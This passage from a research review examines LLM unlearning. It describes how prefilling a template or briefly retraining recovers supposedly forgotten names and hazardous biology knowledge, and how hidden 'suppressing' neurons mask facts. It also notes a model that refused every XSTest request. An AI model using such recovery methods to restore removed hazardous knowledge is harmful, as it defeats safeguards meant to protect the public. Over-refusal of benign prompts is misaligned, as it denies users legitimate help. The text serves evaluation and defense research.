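Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, examined which words uniform unlearning suppresses. They unlearned ten of TOFU's invented authors from a Llama-2-7B chat model and looked at questions that give an author's birthplace and date of birth and ask for the full name. For the novelist in the earlier example, the answer might be:

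The full name of the author born in Turku in March 1961 is **Ilka Torvenius**.

The unmarked words are the template, which is much the same for every author, and the marked ones are the keyword. Yoon and colleagues tracked

loss ratio = average loss on template tokens / average loss on keyword tokens

This ratio rose steadily during unlearning, so training was lowering the template's probability faster than the name's. Suppose each template token has fallen to a probability of 0.001 and each name token only to 0.5. The losses are then 6.9 and 0.69, and the ratio is 10. The model would almost never write this sentence, so an ordinary test would count the name as forgotten. But each name token still has a probability of 0.5 once the template is in place, and anyone can supply the template.

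When Yoon and colleagues supplied the template up to the word "is", the model completed it with the correct name about 90% of the time, even late in unlearning. That is only about nine of ten authors' names, but the names are invented, so a model that had forgotten them should get almost none right. The forgetting was shallow in the same way as a refusal that depends on its first words.

Yoon and colleagues attribute this to repetition. The questions and answers all follow the same patterns, so every example lowers the probability of the same template words, while only a few examples lower the probability of each name. Gradient ascent probably makes the imbalance worse, since it pushes hardest on words that are already unlikely. A loss that weights every token equally can therefore still concentrate its effect on a few tokens, which may not be the ones that carry the facts.

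To fix this, they had GPT-4o rewrite the questions in many forms before unlearning, and discarded versions that were too similar. The loss ratio then settled near 1. With the template supplied, the model gave 30% of the names after 25 steps of unlearning and none at later checkpoints. Forgetting also took fewer steps, which helped preserve other knowledge. The average score on the retain set was 0.31, compared with 0.16 without the rewriting.

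More varied questions were enough to move the suppression onto the names, even though the loss still weighted every token equally, and this is good evidence for the coverage explanation. The experiment also gives a reason to target keywords, since training can't lower a loss on the names alone by suppressing the template. Yoon and colleagues tested only methods that weight every token equally, so the benefit of targeting keywords remains an inference. The labeled-token runs by Yüce and colleagues give it some support, because a bounded loss on the fact-stating words worked much better on paraphrases than the same loss on all words. Varied questions and a keyword loss could also be combined, because a loss on the name after one template might not suppress it after another.

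*Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning* (Yan, Liu and Jiang, 2025) reports a more conventional prefilling test on Llama-2-7B after unlearning hazardous biology. With 20 tokens supplied, the original model produced unwanted content in 38.6% of cases. The rate was 29.5% after NPO, 40.4% after NPO with a retain loss, and 35.0% after DOOR, the unweighted version of W-DOOR. The paper's own method, PRISM, which trains the model to withstand small disturbances to its hidden states and weights, lowered the rate only to 27.9%. The PRISM model also refused every request in XSTest, although the original model already refused 88%.

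### Retraining and the return of names

Supplying the template reveals a name without changing the model, but retraining can restore the template itself. In one of Yoon and colleagues' comparisons, 23 training steps on questions about other authors' names brought back 80% of the forgotten names. Training on other facts about the forgotten authors brought back none, even after 47 steps, although that text contained their names. Having the same sentence pattern as the forgotten answers mattered more than having the same subject. None of the names returned after 50 steps of unlearning with varied questions.

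They found a similar pattern with hazardous biology. They took sentences from an article that a model had unlearned and replaced the technical terms with unrelated words such as "caravans" and "stalactites". After about 24 steps of training on this nonsense, the model answered questions about the article almost as well as it had before unlearning. But the altered sentences still contained the abbreviated names of the enzymes the questions were about, so their subject matter may also have contributed to the recovery.

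Models that had only learned to decline, through DPO or training on "I don't know" replies, did worse than those trained with gradient ascent or NPO. They stopped giving the names sooner, but almost all the names came back within a few steps.

### Neurons that hide a fact

Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, looked for the cause inside the network. They estimated how much each neuron contributes to the correct answer:

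influence = activation × ∂P(answer) / ∂activation

A neuron with positive influence makes the answer more likely, and one with negative influence makes it less likely. Erasing a fact should weaken the positive influences, but in most of the models the researchers examined, unlearning mainly strengthened the negative ones. They call the neurons responsible "spurious unlearning neurons".

Suppose ten neurons each add 1 to the logit for "Turku". Unlearning could remove all ten contributions, or it could train one other neuron to subtract 10. The output is the same either way, but in the second case the fact returns as soon as further training disturbs that neuron. The change is then shallow inside the network, even if it affects tokens throughout the response.

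To discourage this, Yang and colleagues' method, SSIUU, adds a penalty to GradDiff that keeps negative influences from changing between training steps. They trained models to unlearn facts about celebrities until accuracy was 0%, then retrained them either on a tenth of the forget set, with test questions taken from the rest, or on 1,000 everyday instructions from Alpaca. The table shows accuracy on the forgotten facts after retraining for models with 3 billion parameters.

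| Method | Llama-3.2, part of forget set | Llama-3.2, Alpaca | Qwen2.5, part of forget set | Qwen2.5, Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 68% | 17% | 53% | 64% |
| GradDiff | 48% | 33% | 28% | 23% |
| DPO | 32% | 15% | 48% | 36% |
| NPO | 18% | 19% | 23% | 18% |
| RMU | 53% | 14% | 42% | 24% |
| SSIUU | 15% | 13% | 5% | 13% |

Yang and colleagues treat 33% as the accuracy of random choice, so a model at 0% was avoiding the right answers. A rise to 15% or 20% could mean only that it avoided them less. That can't explain the 68% for gradient ascent, since those facts were not in the retraining data.

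SSIUU differs from GradDiff only in the penalty and did better in all four columns, which supports the idea that hidden knowledge causes much of the recovery. But on Llama, plain NPO came close to SSIUU without such a penalty.

### How much retraining proves

RMU is particularly easy to reverse. Yan and colleagues made models unlearn the Harry Potter books, then retrained them for 50 steps on 100 passages from the books. Verbatim recall scores rose from 0.4 to 91.9 out of 100 with RMU, but only from 0 to 3.0 with NPO and a retain loss. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports that RMU models regained 27 percentage points of accuracy in another test, on hazardous knowledge in Llama-3.1-8B.

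The same paper warns that some models regain little only because unlearning has already ruined their general abilities, so a small recovery is a good sign only if the model still works. The size of the recovery is also hard to compare across methods, because they can start from different levels of forgetting. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) therefore compares models that had forgotten equally much before retraining, and models unlearned with its method still recovered less than the baseline.

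Newer defenses seem better at preventing the return of exact wording than the return of knowledge. After 100 steps of retraining on the Harry Potter text, verbatim recall was 6.8 with PRISM and 20.6 with NPO, but the scores on questions about the books were almost the same, at 33.0 and 34.1. DOOR and task vectors, which had hardly removed the books, scored 38.8 and 34.3, so most of the knowledge had probably returned in every case. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) reports a similar imbalance for its own method, PARS. After retraining on forgotten news articles, verbatim recall was 61% lower with PARS than with an earlier method designed to resist retraining, but knowledge of the articles was only 19% lower.

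Facts came back fastest in a very small model. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, Rupa and Andy (2026) trained a network with 810,496 parameters to recite a secret, edited different parts of it to suppress the secret, then retrained it on the secret. The probability of the secret passed 90% within one to three training steps, depending on which part they edited.

The secret's quick return is weaker evidence of shallow unlearning than it seems, because the unedited model, which already knew the secret, took two steps by the same count. The comparison also lacks a model that had never learned the secret, so the quick return may just be new learning. During fifty steps of training on similar text that did not contain the secret, the secret's probability never rose above 0.26%. So the suppression failed only when the training data contained the secret.

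Rupa and Andy have separate evidence that unlearning leaves traces. They trained a linear classifier to tell, from a model's hidden states, whether the model had memorized a passage, and tested it on passages the classifier had not seen. On Pythia-70M, it was 92.9% accurate both before and after gradient ascent or NPO. This doesn't prove that the text itself is recoverable, since the classifier detects only that the model memorized a passage. Part of the signal also has nothing to do with memorization, because a randomly initialized network produced more than half of the trained model's average signal, although not in the deepest layers.

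The classifier also failed to recognize a secret added by fine-tuning, even though it worked on passages memorized in pretraining. TOFU adds its facts by fine-tuning too, so results on it may not apply to facts a model learned in pretraining. The tests on famous people by Ye and colleagues and by Yang and colleagues avoid this problem.

Yoon and colleagues, Yang and colleagues, Yan and colleagues, and Rupa and Andy did not include a loss that selects tokens in their retraining experiments, and their explanations lead to different predictions for one. If facts return because retraining restores a suppressed template, unlearning with a loss aimed at the names should survive retraining better, because it leaves the template alone and has to suppress the names themselves. If facts return because unlearning added neurons that hide them, targeting fewer tokens may not help, and could even make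 the facts easier to recover, since a few neurons might be enough to block so few words.
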